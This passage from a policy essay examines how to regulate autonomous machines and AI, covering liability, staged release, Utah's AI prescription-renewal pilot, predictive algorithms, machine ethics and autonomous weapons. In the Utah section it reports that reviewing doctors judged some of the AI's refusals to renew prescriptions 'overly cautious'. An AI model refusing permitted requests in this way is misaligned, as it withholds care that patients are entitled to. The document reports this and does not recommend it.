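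Shavell (2012) shows in a simplified model that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to examine safe machines as well as dangerous ones. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that getting a dollar to a victim costs at least another dollar in legal and other expenses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise puts the victims' share of awards at about 50 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which avoids ordinary lawsuits.

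Shavell concluded that liability suits most everyday accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that using the two together generally works best. Regulators lack full information and companies can avoid paying in full for harm, so each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. This supports combining lawsuits with approval in dangerous fields, rather than Thierer's general preference for acting afterwards.

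In Robohub's *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (2016), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, proposed that officials write no special safety rules at first and rely on liability instead. For about a decade, makers would pay double damages for crashes in which their systems were at fault. Templeton put the average cost of insuring a human driver at 6 cents a mile, so with doubled damages a car would have to be twice as safe to match that cost. A maker could still release a car that was only 10 percent safer, but it would cost 10.8 cents a mile. By Shavell's reasoning, doubling is right only if makers would otherwise escape half of what they owe. If they already pay for every crash they cause, doubling could keep useful cars off the road.

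Even ordinary liability can delay the release of a good machine. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) reviewed earlier vehicle lawsuits and concluded that manufacturers were right to worry about how juries would decide. They described this worry as one of the greatest obstacles to faster release. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) modelled a world where travellers no longer drive. He found that making manufacturers strictly liable to victims would leave the risk of accidents about the same as with no liability. He proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead.

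Lawyers disagree about how well liability would control the developers of the most capable AI models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give lawsuits an important but secondary role, and would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one. Weil replies that liability addresses the main problem, that developers create risks of catastrophe that other people bear. But liability works only up to the amount a developer can pay, and Weil's own example, an AI system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, could do more damage than any company could cover. Ramakrishnan argues in a separate article that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. If so, liability could reduce the information that everyone else needs to decide whether to stop using a system.

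### Testing first or releasing now

RAND compared release dates for cars that were already better than human drivers. A regulator usually has to decide without knowing whether a machine is better than what it replaces. An invented example shows how much the decision depends on whether anyone can withdraw the machine if it turns out to be worse.

Suppose a system would be in use for ten years. Compared with what it replaces, it would save 1,000 lives a year if it is good and cause 3,000 more deaths a year if it is bad. Let *p* be the probability that it is good, and count every death equally, whether the machine or the delay causes it.

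If the only alternative is to refuse the system for good, each year of use saves 1,000*p* − 3,000(1 − *p*) lives on average, so releasing it is better when *p* is above 75 percent.

Suppose that a year of testing, with the system out of use, would show for certain whether it is good. Testing gives up the lives a good system would save in the first year but avoids every death from a bad one, so its expected saving is 9,000*p* lives. Releasing the system immediately, with no way to withdraw it, has an expected saving of 10,000*p* − 30,000(1 − *p*) lives. Immediate release saves more only when *p* is above 30/31, or about 97 percent. A regulator who was 90 percent sure the system was good would expect to save 8,100 lives by testing first, but only 6,000 by releasing it immediately.

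The result changes if the regulator can withdraw a bad system after a year. Immediate release then loses at most 3,000 lives, and on average it saves 10,000*p* − 3,000(1 − *p*). This is more than testing saves whenever *p* is above 75 percent. Under both policies, a good system is in use from the second year on and a bad one is not. The policies differ only in the first year, when the choice is the same as the simple one between use and refusal. At 90 percent confidence, immediate release now saves 8,700 lives on average, 600 more than testing.

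The speed of withdrawal makes a large difference:

| Time taken to withdraw a bad system | Confidence needed for immediate release to beat a year of testing |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 43% |
| 1 year | 75% |
| 2 years | 86% |
| 5 years | 94% |
| Never, within the ten years | 97% |

People who disagree about releasing a machine may therefore agree about how likely it is to be safe. If two people are both 90 percent confident, the one who expects an unsafe machine to be withdrawn quickly should favour release, and the one who expects it to stay in use regardless should favour testing. The example makes both options look better than they are, because a real test can miss a bad system, and so can a year of real use. If the system were a driverless car, 3,000 extra deaths would add about 8 percent to the more than 39,000 that the surgeon counted on American roads in a year. Officials could easily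 overlook that increase unless they recorded which crashes involved the machine.

Withdrawal can also be slow after the first warning, as it was with the Therac-25. Templeton expects makers of driverless cars to act faster, because they can send a software correction to every car at almost no cost. But he rejects stopping the whole fleet while they prepare and check the correction, arguing that several stoppages a year would ruin the business. People would therefore remain exposed to a known fault until the correction arrived. A correction that works does as much good as a withdrawal and keeps the benefits of the machine, but if it fails, people remain exposed for longer, as they did after AECL's first modification of the Therac-25.

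## The case for releasing machines by stages

The comparison of testing with immediate release assumed that a regulator either keeps a machine out of use or lets everyone have it. A regulator can also release it by stages, to a few people first and then to more. A fault that shows up early then harms few people, and the machine is used in real conditions sooner than if it were kept in a laboratory.

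### Road trials modelled on drug trials

David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed releasing driverless cars in stages in 2017, modeled on the approval of new drugs. Rea describes the steps in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*. The developer first tests the driving program in simulated landscapes and climates. If it performs acceptably, cars go onto a limited set of real roads with trained human "co-pilots". Permits for monitored use come next, and the regulator eases restrictions as the cars meet performance goals. Monitoring continues after approval, as it does for drugs.

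London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why ordinary vehicle tests would be inadequate for autonomous cars. A regulator can set a fixed standard for brakes because everyone knows the conditions in which brakes work. With cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic are suitable. An autonomous car has to make that judgement itself, in situations that nobody can fully list beforehand. The human driving test is also inadequate, since it assumes that a person who can handle a short course has the other abilities that driving requires.

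They would therefore have the regulator approve a vehicle together with its operating domain. Their example is a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots. Before the company could send the same truck, with the same software, to any address in a city, the truck would have to undergo more testing, because it would meet situations that the first approval did not cover.

In simulation and on closed tracks, developers try to make the car fail so they can learn its limits. On real roads, they start in ideal conditions and move to harder ones, choosing the situations deliberately. London and Danks regard a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" as fairly uninformative because it leaves out where the car drove. In the last stage, engineers supervise the car in uncontrolled conditions and log every intervention to measure its reliability.

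A car moves to the next stage when the developer thinks it is ready and the regulator agrees. London and Danks would have the regulator set the thresholds after public consultation, and they suggest that the first ones might be hours driven without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate. The regulator could compel companies to hand over all their test data and could require changes to cars already approved. It could also pass on what it learned from one company's failures, which competitors would be unlikely to share with each other. London and Danks accept that this would slow some development.

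Developers can also gather evidence from real conditions before the machine is allowed to act, using what engineers call *shadow mode*. The machine receives the same information as the person doing the job and records what it would have done, but nobody acts on its output. The developer then compares the machine's choices with the person's, and where they differ, somebody has to find out which was right. This works well when each decision is independent of the others, as when a doctor renews a prescription. It works less well for driving, because the driver's action changes what happens next. If the program would have braked and the driver swerved, the recording shows only what followed the swerve.

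### California's permits

California already licenses driverless cars by stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to put them into service, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the state had previously barred. The new rules also set stricter requirements for safety cases and reporting, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission.

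The mileage requirement is a poor test of how often a car will be in a fatal accident. Tutt's figure for American roads in 2012 is about one fatal accident per 88 million miles of driving, so almost any car would get through 50,000 miles without one. Driving that distance can reveal frequent faults, but the safety case has to provide the rest of the argument that the car is safe.

The department can also move a company back to an earlier stage. When it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

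### Utah's automated prescriptions

In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not allow this, but that Utah waived its rules and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah granted the waiver through a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which an authority suspends particular rules for one product for a limited time and monitors the results.

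A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it began with a list of 192 permitted drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

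| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ. Fortune (2026), for example, reported a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of drug. The agreement lists several performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. State officials have said only that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage.

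Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28 percent and passed those cases on. Doctors thought 69 percent of these decisions were appropriate and the rest "overly cautious". According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

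A higher published figure, 97 percent, is the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors accepted the renewal. A second doctor looked at a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the score. A fair check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they were judging recommendations they had already seen, which may have made them more likely to agree. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

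About three months into the pilot, Utah reported on its page for the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, although a Doctronic founder had told *Fortune* that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

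### Who objected, and what the state changed

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it will not apply in phase two, when the patient may have the pills before a doctor reviews the case.

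Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed stricter terms. The state wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and to have blood tests on file for some drugs. It also wanted the system to ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. The state later reported that it had removed one drug.

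Critics wanted the system to consult each patient's full medical record, which can show a failing kidney or a treatment that another doctor has stopped. The Office preferred to encourage this rather than require it. It noted that pharmacists in most states may issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and that about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A requirement would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet. But the Office conceded that the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and missing information matters most for the chronic illnesses that the pilot covers.

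Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memorandum, the Office also proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. Without these changes, the courts might have given patients little protection at a time when the state had also suspended its licensing rules.

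### Updates between stages

Approval by stages assumes that the machine in the second stage is the one that passed the first. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after doctors found some of its refusals too cautious. That might help patients, but the tuned version would make some decisions that doctors had not reviewed in the earlier one. The agreement provides for regular updates and does not require the count of 250 patients to restart when they are made.

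The FDA has a procedure for this problem in medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer applying for approval submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test each new version, what results a version must reach, and how the changes could affect risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the company can release updates that follow the plan without applying again. It must apply again for any other significant change. The agency may also require the company to report when an updated device does not work as planned.

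In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Under an agreed plan, the maker could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. To claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review.

This answers part of Winfield's objection that a certificate no longer describes a system that keeps learning, because the FDA approves the range of changes as well as the first version. But the manufacturer still tests its own updates, and a plan of this kind doesn't limit how many patients receive a new version first, so a faulty update could reach all of them at once.

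### An economic model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. They assume that the new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, that firms in many sectors can use it, and that nobody knows whether its misuse will lead to a disaster. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's use and productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot go back to the old one.

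Society learns by watching. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster comes at a random time, so each quiet year makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Let *q* be the initial probability that it is dangerous, and λ the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology would cause its disaster. After *t* quiet years, the probability has fallen to

*q*e^(−λ*t*) / (*q*e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose that *q* is 50 percent and that a dangerous technology takes an average of five years to cause a disaster. After five years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous is 27 percent, and after ten it is 12 percent.

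The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. Surprisingly, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm once some sectors can no longer stop using it. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, and Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors could work best.

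The model supports starting slowly, mainly because information arrives as time passes. Gans (2024), another economist, argues that if people learn about harms only by using the technology, waiting teaches them little and earlier adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. Which assumption fits depends on the machine. The Therac-25's faults appeared only in use, and another year in the factory might not have revealed them. But use in two hospitals would have revealed them just as well as use in eleven, if somebody had investigated the first injuries. Staged release is meant to let people learn from use without putting so much at risk that it becomes hard to reverse.

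### What a small pilot is worth

Suppose the system in the invented ten-year example first runs as a pilot for one year at 1 percent of full scale, and that this year shows for certain whether it is good. If the system is bad, 30 lives are lost in the first year instead of 3,000. If it is good, it saves 10 lives that year instead of 1,000, so the pilot saves 990 fewer lives than full release would. If *p* is the probability that the system is good, the pilot saves 9,010*p* − 30(1 − *p*) lives on average over the ten years.

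| Probability that the system is good | One year of testing, out of use | One-year pilot at 1% | Full release, bad system withdrawn after a year | Full release, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 4,490 | 3,500 | −10,000 |
| 75% | 6,750 | 6,750 | 6,750 | 0 |
| 90% | 8,100 | 8,106 | 8,700 | 6,000 |

On these assumptions, a pilot is never the single best choice. Testing the system before it is used does slightly better below 75 percent, and a full release does better above 75 percent, as long as somebody withdraws a bad system after a year.

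The pilot becomes valuable when those alternatives are worse than the example supposes. Tests done before a machine is in use often cannot show how it will behave among real patients or in real traffic. If the only other choice were to refuse the system for good, the pilot would save more lives whenever the chance that the system is good exceeded about 0.3 percent. A full release can also be hard to undo. If nobody could withdraw the system, a full release would beat the pilot only if that chance exceeded about 97 percent.

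The example also assumes that the pilot always detects a bad system, which makes the pilot look more effective than it may be. If it missed one bad system in ten, and nobody withdrew the system later, a bad system would cause 2,730 deaths on average: 30 in the pilot year and a tenth of the 27,000 in the following nine years. Small pilots do miss rare failures. A prescription system that made a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 78 percent chance of making no such error with Utah's first 250 patients. Pilots also tend to begin with the easy cases, as Utah's does by leaving out the riskiest drugs, so a good result is weak evidence about the harder ones. London and Danks's rule that approval covers only the tested conditions is a sensible response to the problem of harder cases, but catching rare failures requires more use, with somebody still looking for errors.

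### The people in the first stage

London and Danks accept that their last stage is partly an experiment on other road users, who never agreed to take part. They reply that laboratories cannot reproduce everything, so some learning will happen on public roads whatever the rules are, and it is better to have a regulator who can halt or adjust the experiment. This is a convincing argument against uncontrolled release, but it does not show that the experiment is fair to the people who live where the cars are first used.

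Utah's pilot comes closer to proper consent. Patients learn that they are dealing with an AI, agree to take part, and can ask for a doctor at any point. But it is meant especially for people in rural areas and people without a regular doctor, and a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment is less free to refuse than one with a doctor nearby.

### Moving back down

A company that has passed one stage has a strong incentive to move to the next. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, and told Fierce Healthcare that they would like to add injected drugs. Nobody has a similar incentive to send a system back. The agreement sets the number of patients after which phases one and two end, but it does not specify any result that would return the system to an earlier phase. The share of renewals that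 doctors check also falls as use grows. A smaller share can still provide as much evidence, since 5 percent of 10,000 renewals is 500, but most patients harmed by an error would be outside the sample.

The record so far is less one-sided than this suggests. California sent Cruise back a stage, and Utah removed a drug from the list and kept the system in phase one for at least seven months. Officials had to decide to act in both cases, whereas a time limit takes effect without a decision. Utah's waiver runs for 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more. The ordinary rules then apply again unless the legislature has changed them.

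## The case that some decisions should stay with people whatever the tests show

Utah, California and the FDA all treat good results as a reason to let a machine do more. Some people think that for certain decisions no result would be good enough to justify using a machine. They object to programs that decide what happens to people by predicting their future, to machines that settle moral questions on which experts disagree, and to weapons that choose whom to kill. Verification cannot settle these objections, because it checks whether a machine does its job correctly, and they doubt that a machine should have the job at all. One way to test each objection is to suppose that everyone knows the machine to be more accurate than people. If the objection disappears, it was about the shortcomings of today's machines.

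### Deciding about people by predicting their future

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make a decision about them based on that prediction. American courts, for example, use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear. The term excludes programs that apply fixed eligibility rules and programs that learn to mark essays by copying human graders.

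To illustrate the problem, they imagine a state that drops its age limit for driving. Anyone can get a licence if they pass a driving test and a model rates them as unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict crashes, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence, some families move house to improve their scores, and people who are refused cannot find out why.

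Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight with serious consequences. They identify seven recurring flaws, which better testing could cure to very different degrees:

| Flaw | Example | What better testing could do |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend | Cure much of it, if a trial measures what the decisions lead to |
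| Developers predict a stand-in for what they care about | A health program used patients' costs to estimate their needs | Reveal it, but only where somebody can measure the real goal |
| The training data do not match the setting | In some places that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data | Cure much of it, through local tests and adjustment |
| Many outcomes are hard to predict | A sepsis tool scored 0.63 in a later study, after its maker had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 | Reveal it, but not cure it |
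| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones | Measure it, but not decide which kind of fairness matters |
| People cannot effectively challenge a decision | A Dutch program wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Nothing, since the remedy is explanations and appeals |
| People adapt their behaviour to the program | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect theirs | Little before release, though monitoring could show it later |

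Each sepsis score is the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool before the later study appeared, and they could have discovered the problem by testing it locally.

Most of the flaws are failures of validation, because the program predicts the wrong thing or predicts the right thing for no useful purpose. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions that developers should answer about whether the predictive task is legitimate.

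The flaw involving groups is partly mathematical. Suppose a program sorts defendants into high risk, of whom 60 percent reoffend, and low risk, of whom 20 percent do, and that these rates hold in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 40 people reoffend, so the program must have rated 50 as high risk, including 20 who do not reoffend. In the second group 30 people reoffend, so it must have rated 25 as high risk, including 10 who do not. Among people who do not reoffend, the program therefore rates 20 of 60, or 33 percent, as high risk in the first group and 10 of 70, or 14 percent, in the second. The rating means the same thing in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high risk in the first. Only perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending would remove the conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

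The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose eight cases that were consequential and well documented, which makes them a poor sample of all such systems. All the evidence for one case, a life insurance program called Velogica, is partial or circumstantial.

A program of this kind could well be more accurate than the officials it replaces. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. COMPAS is a weaker example, since a study that Wang and colleagues cite found it no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. But better predictions would not fix most of the flaws. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out and still not know whether extra tutoring would help, because the student may be moving to another city. A program that accurately predicts who will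 be arrested may still be wrong about who will commit crimes.

The argument would lose most of its force if a controlled trial showed that the program's decisions left people better off, and if those people could understand and challenge them. Wang and colleagues allow for this. In their 2023 draft they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers have to justify each one, and in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they make the narrower claim that the method fails on its own terms. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest alternatives that don't require a person to decide, namely simple published rules or lotteries among qualified applicants, and point out that a formula simple enough to work out by hand often predicts about as well as machine learning. They are therefore placing a demanding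 burden of proof on one method of deciding.

Some authorities reserve such decisions for people. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any policy requirement, including the prohibitions, where the law and government-wide policy permit. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. The word "solely" weakens the rule further, because an official who approved whatever the program recommended would probably still comply.

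### Machines that would have to make moral choices

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped found *machine ethics*, the study of how to build moral principles into machines. They hold that a machine should act on its own only in areas where ethicists agree about what is right. One of their examples is a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot has to weigh the patient's freedom to choose against the harm of a missed dose to decide whether to accept the refusal, ask again later or tell a doctor. The Andersons used a learning program to derive a general principle from cases on which ethicists agreed.

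Engineers can test whether the robot follows that principle, but where ethicists disagree, there are no agreed answers to score a machine against. Nobody can clearly say what it means for a machine to be "more accurate than people" at choosing between injuring a passenger and injuring a pedestrian until somebody settles which choice is right. Supposing that a machine is more accurate therefore gives no reason to drop the Andersons' condition in disputed cases.

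The condition has its own problems. Experts can agree and be wrong. Around 1960, most American doctors thought it right to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Disagreement among ethicists also doesn't make a human decision correct, and sometimes no human can decide in time. A driverless car about to crash will act anyway, and if its designers have programmed it always to brake in a straight line, they have already taken a side in the ethical dispute. The better reason to leave disputed questions to people is that they will give different answers and can explain them when challenged, whereas every copy of a program would impose the same contested answer.

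In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make a stricter proposal, a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents. By this they mean robots that reason about what is morally right, beyond questions of safety, without a user's guidance at the time. Researchers who favor building such robots argue, among other things, that they would prevent harm, earn public trust and reason about morality better than humans do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find these reasons unconvincing and want the moratorium to last until someone offers better ones.

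One argument about harm is that a machine can be safe without any moral reasoning. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, supports this argument, since its patients needed a circuit that shut off the beam and would have gained nothing from a machine that understood why overdoses are wrong. A robot that gives patients medicine is a harder case. It faces a moral choice whenever a patient refuses a dose, and if it cannot reason about that choice, it will follow a rule its designers fixed in advance.

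Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists and commentators that includes Winfield, replied jointly. They distinguished machines designed to avoid unethical consequences, such as those with a good safety circuit, from machines designed to behave ethically by their own reasoning. They gave different reasons for their work but agreed that studying artificial moral agents has scientific value. That is a weak reply to a moratorium on sales, which would not stop the research. Other philosophers have attacked the moratorium itself, arguing that sellers should be free to offer such machines unless critics show a good reason to stop them, and that the benefits justify careful development.

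If people knew that a machine reasoned better about morality than they did, the moratorium would be hard to defend, because one of the rejected reasons would then be true. But people could show this only on questions whose answers they already agreed on, and the Andersons would let machines act on those questions anyway.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Opponents of autonomous weapons say that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it never kills the wrong person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, based this argument on dignity in a 2013 report. He held that letting an algorithm select a person for death treats that person as a target to process, and that somebody who understands what a human life is worth should first consider whether to spare it.

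The argument from *accountability* concerns who can be punished when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon makes choices nobody could foresee, it seems unfair to punish the programmer or the commander, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists the erosion of accountability among the main dangers of these weapons.

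Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replies that human soldiers set a low standard. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it need not protect itself. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He has supported a moratorium on using such robots until they meet the legal standard, but he opposes a permanent ban because it could lead to more civilian deaths.

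Arkin's position is therefore close to that of people who want proof before release, but that proof would be difficult to produce. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, which testers can score at least in clear cases. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no agreed scale for comparing the two, so this part of the job probably fails the Andersons' condition.

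If Arkin's robots did obey the law better than soldiers, the dignity argument would still stand, but anyone who used it to ban the weapons would have to accept that soldiers would kill more civilians than the robots would have. Those civilians might prefer the robots. The argument is also too broad if it condemns every weapon that kills people without considering them individually, since artillery does that too. It applies best to machines that search for human targets over a wide area or a long time, and hardly at all to those that shoot down missiles.

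Accuracy would help more with the objection about accountability. Fewer wrongful killings would mean fewer deaths for which nobody answers, and a commander who knows from tests how a weapon behaves can more fairly be blamed for using it. A law could also make commanders or states responsible for every attack. Legislators could therefore meet this objection, though they have not yet done so in any treaty devoted to these weapons.

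A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per strike could still lead to more civilian deaths overall. If it killed half as many civilians per strike but armies made three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, allows officials to approve autonomous weapons on sufficient evidence. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

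Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Developers must also test for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults that appear in use.

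Three senior officials review the weapon before formal development begins, and three review it again before the forces may use it. They check the risk to people who are not targets, the test plans and later the results, and whether the weapon is legal. Both reviews start again if a later version's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is stricter than Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which allows updates without restarting the count of patients.

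The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but leaves officials to set the minimum thresholds. Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Outsiders can hardly judge how well this works because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

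On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that AI can enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians", which is close to Arkin's claim. It calls for rigorous testing, but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing, weaken human judgment and lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that at the end of that month the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous systems across the forces.

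The directive is only a policy, so the department can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. A five-day conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the countries instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted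 a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

More than 100 states favoured a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus. Russia worked to prevent stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on coverage by The Guardian and the Associated Press. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where one country cannot block a resolution.

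The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. If better testing let engineers predict a weapon's behaviour, the ban on unpredictable weapons would no longer cover it, but a weapon that directly targets people would stay banned however well it performed.

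## How safe is safe enough, and how much testing would show it

Everyone in this dispute, except people who would refuse a machine whatever its results, needs an *acceptance criterion*, the highest level of risk at which an authority may release a system. Four criteria are common. A machine may have to be at least as safe as the average person, at least as safe as a careful and competent person, as safe as its maker can reasonably make it, or at least as safe as the system it replaces. A driverless car could pass one of these and fail another. The choice of criterion also affects how much testing it takes to show that a car passes.

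### Matching the average driver

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock use this rate as the human benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, the earlier RAND study that Schneier quotes. But the average includes drunk drivers, and alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. On the rough assumptions that alcohol caused all of those crashes and that drunk drivers cover few of the miles, the rate for sober drivers is about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A car could therefore beat the average and still be much more dangerous than a sober driver.

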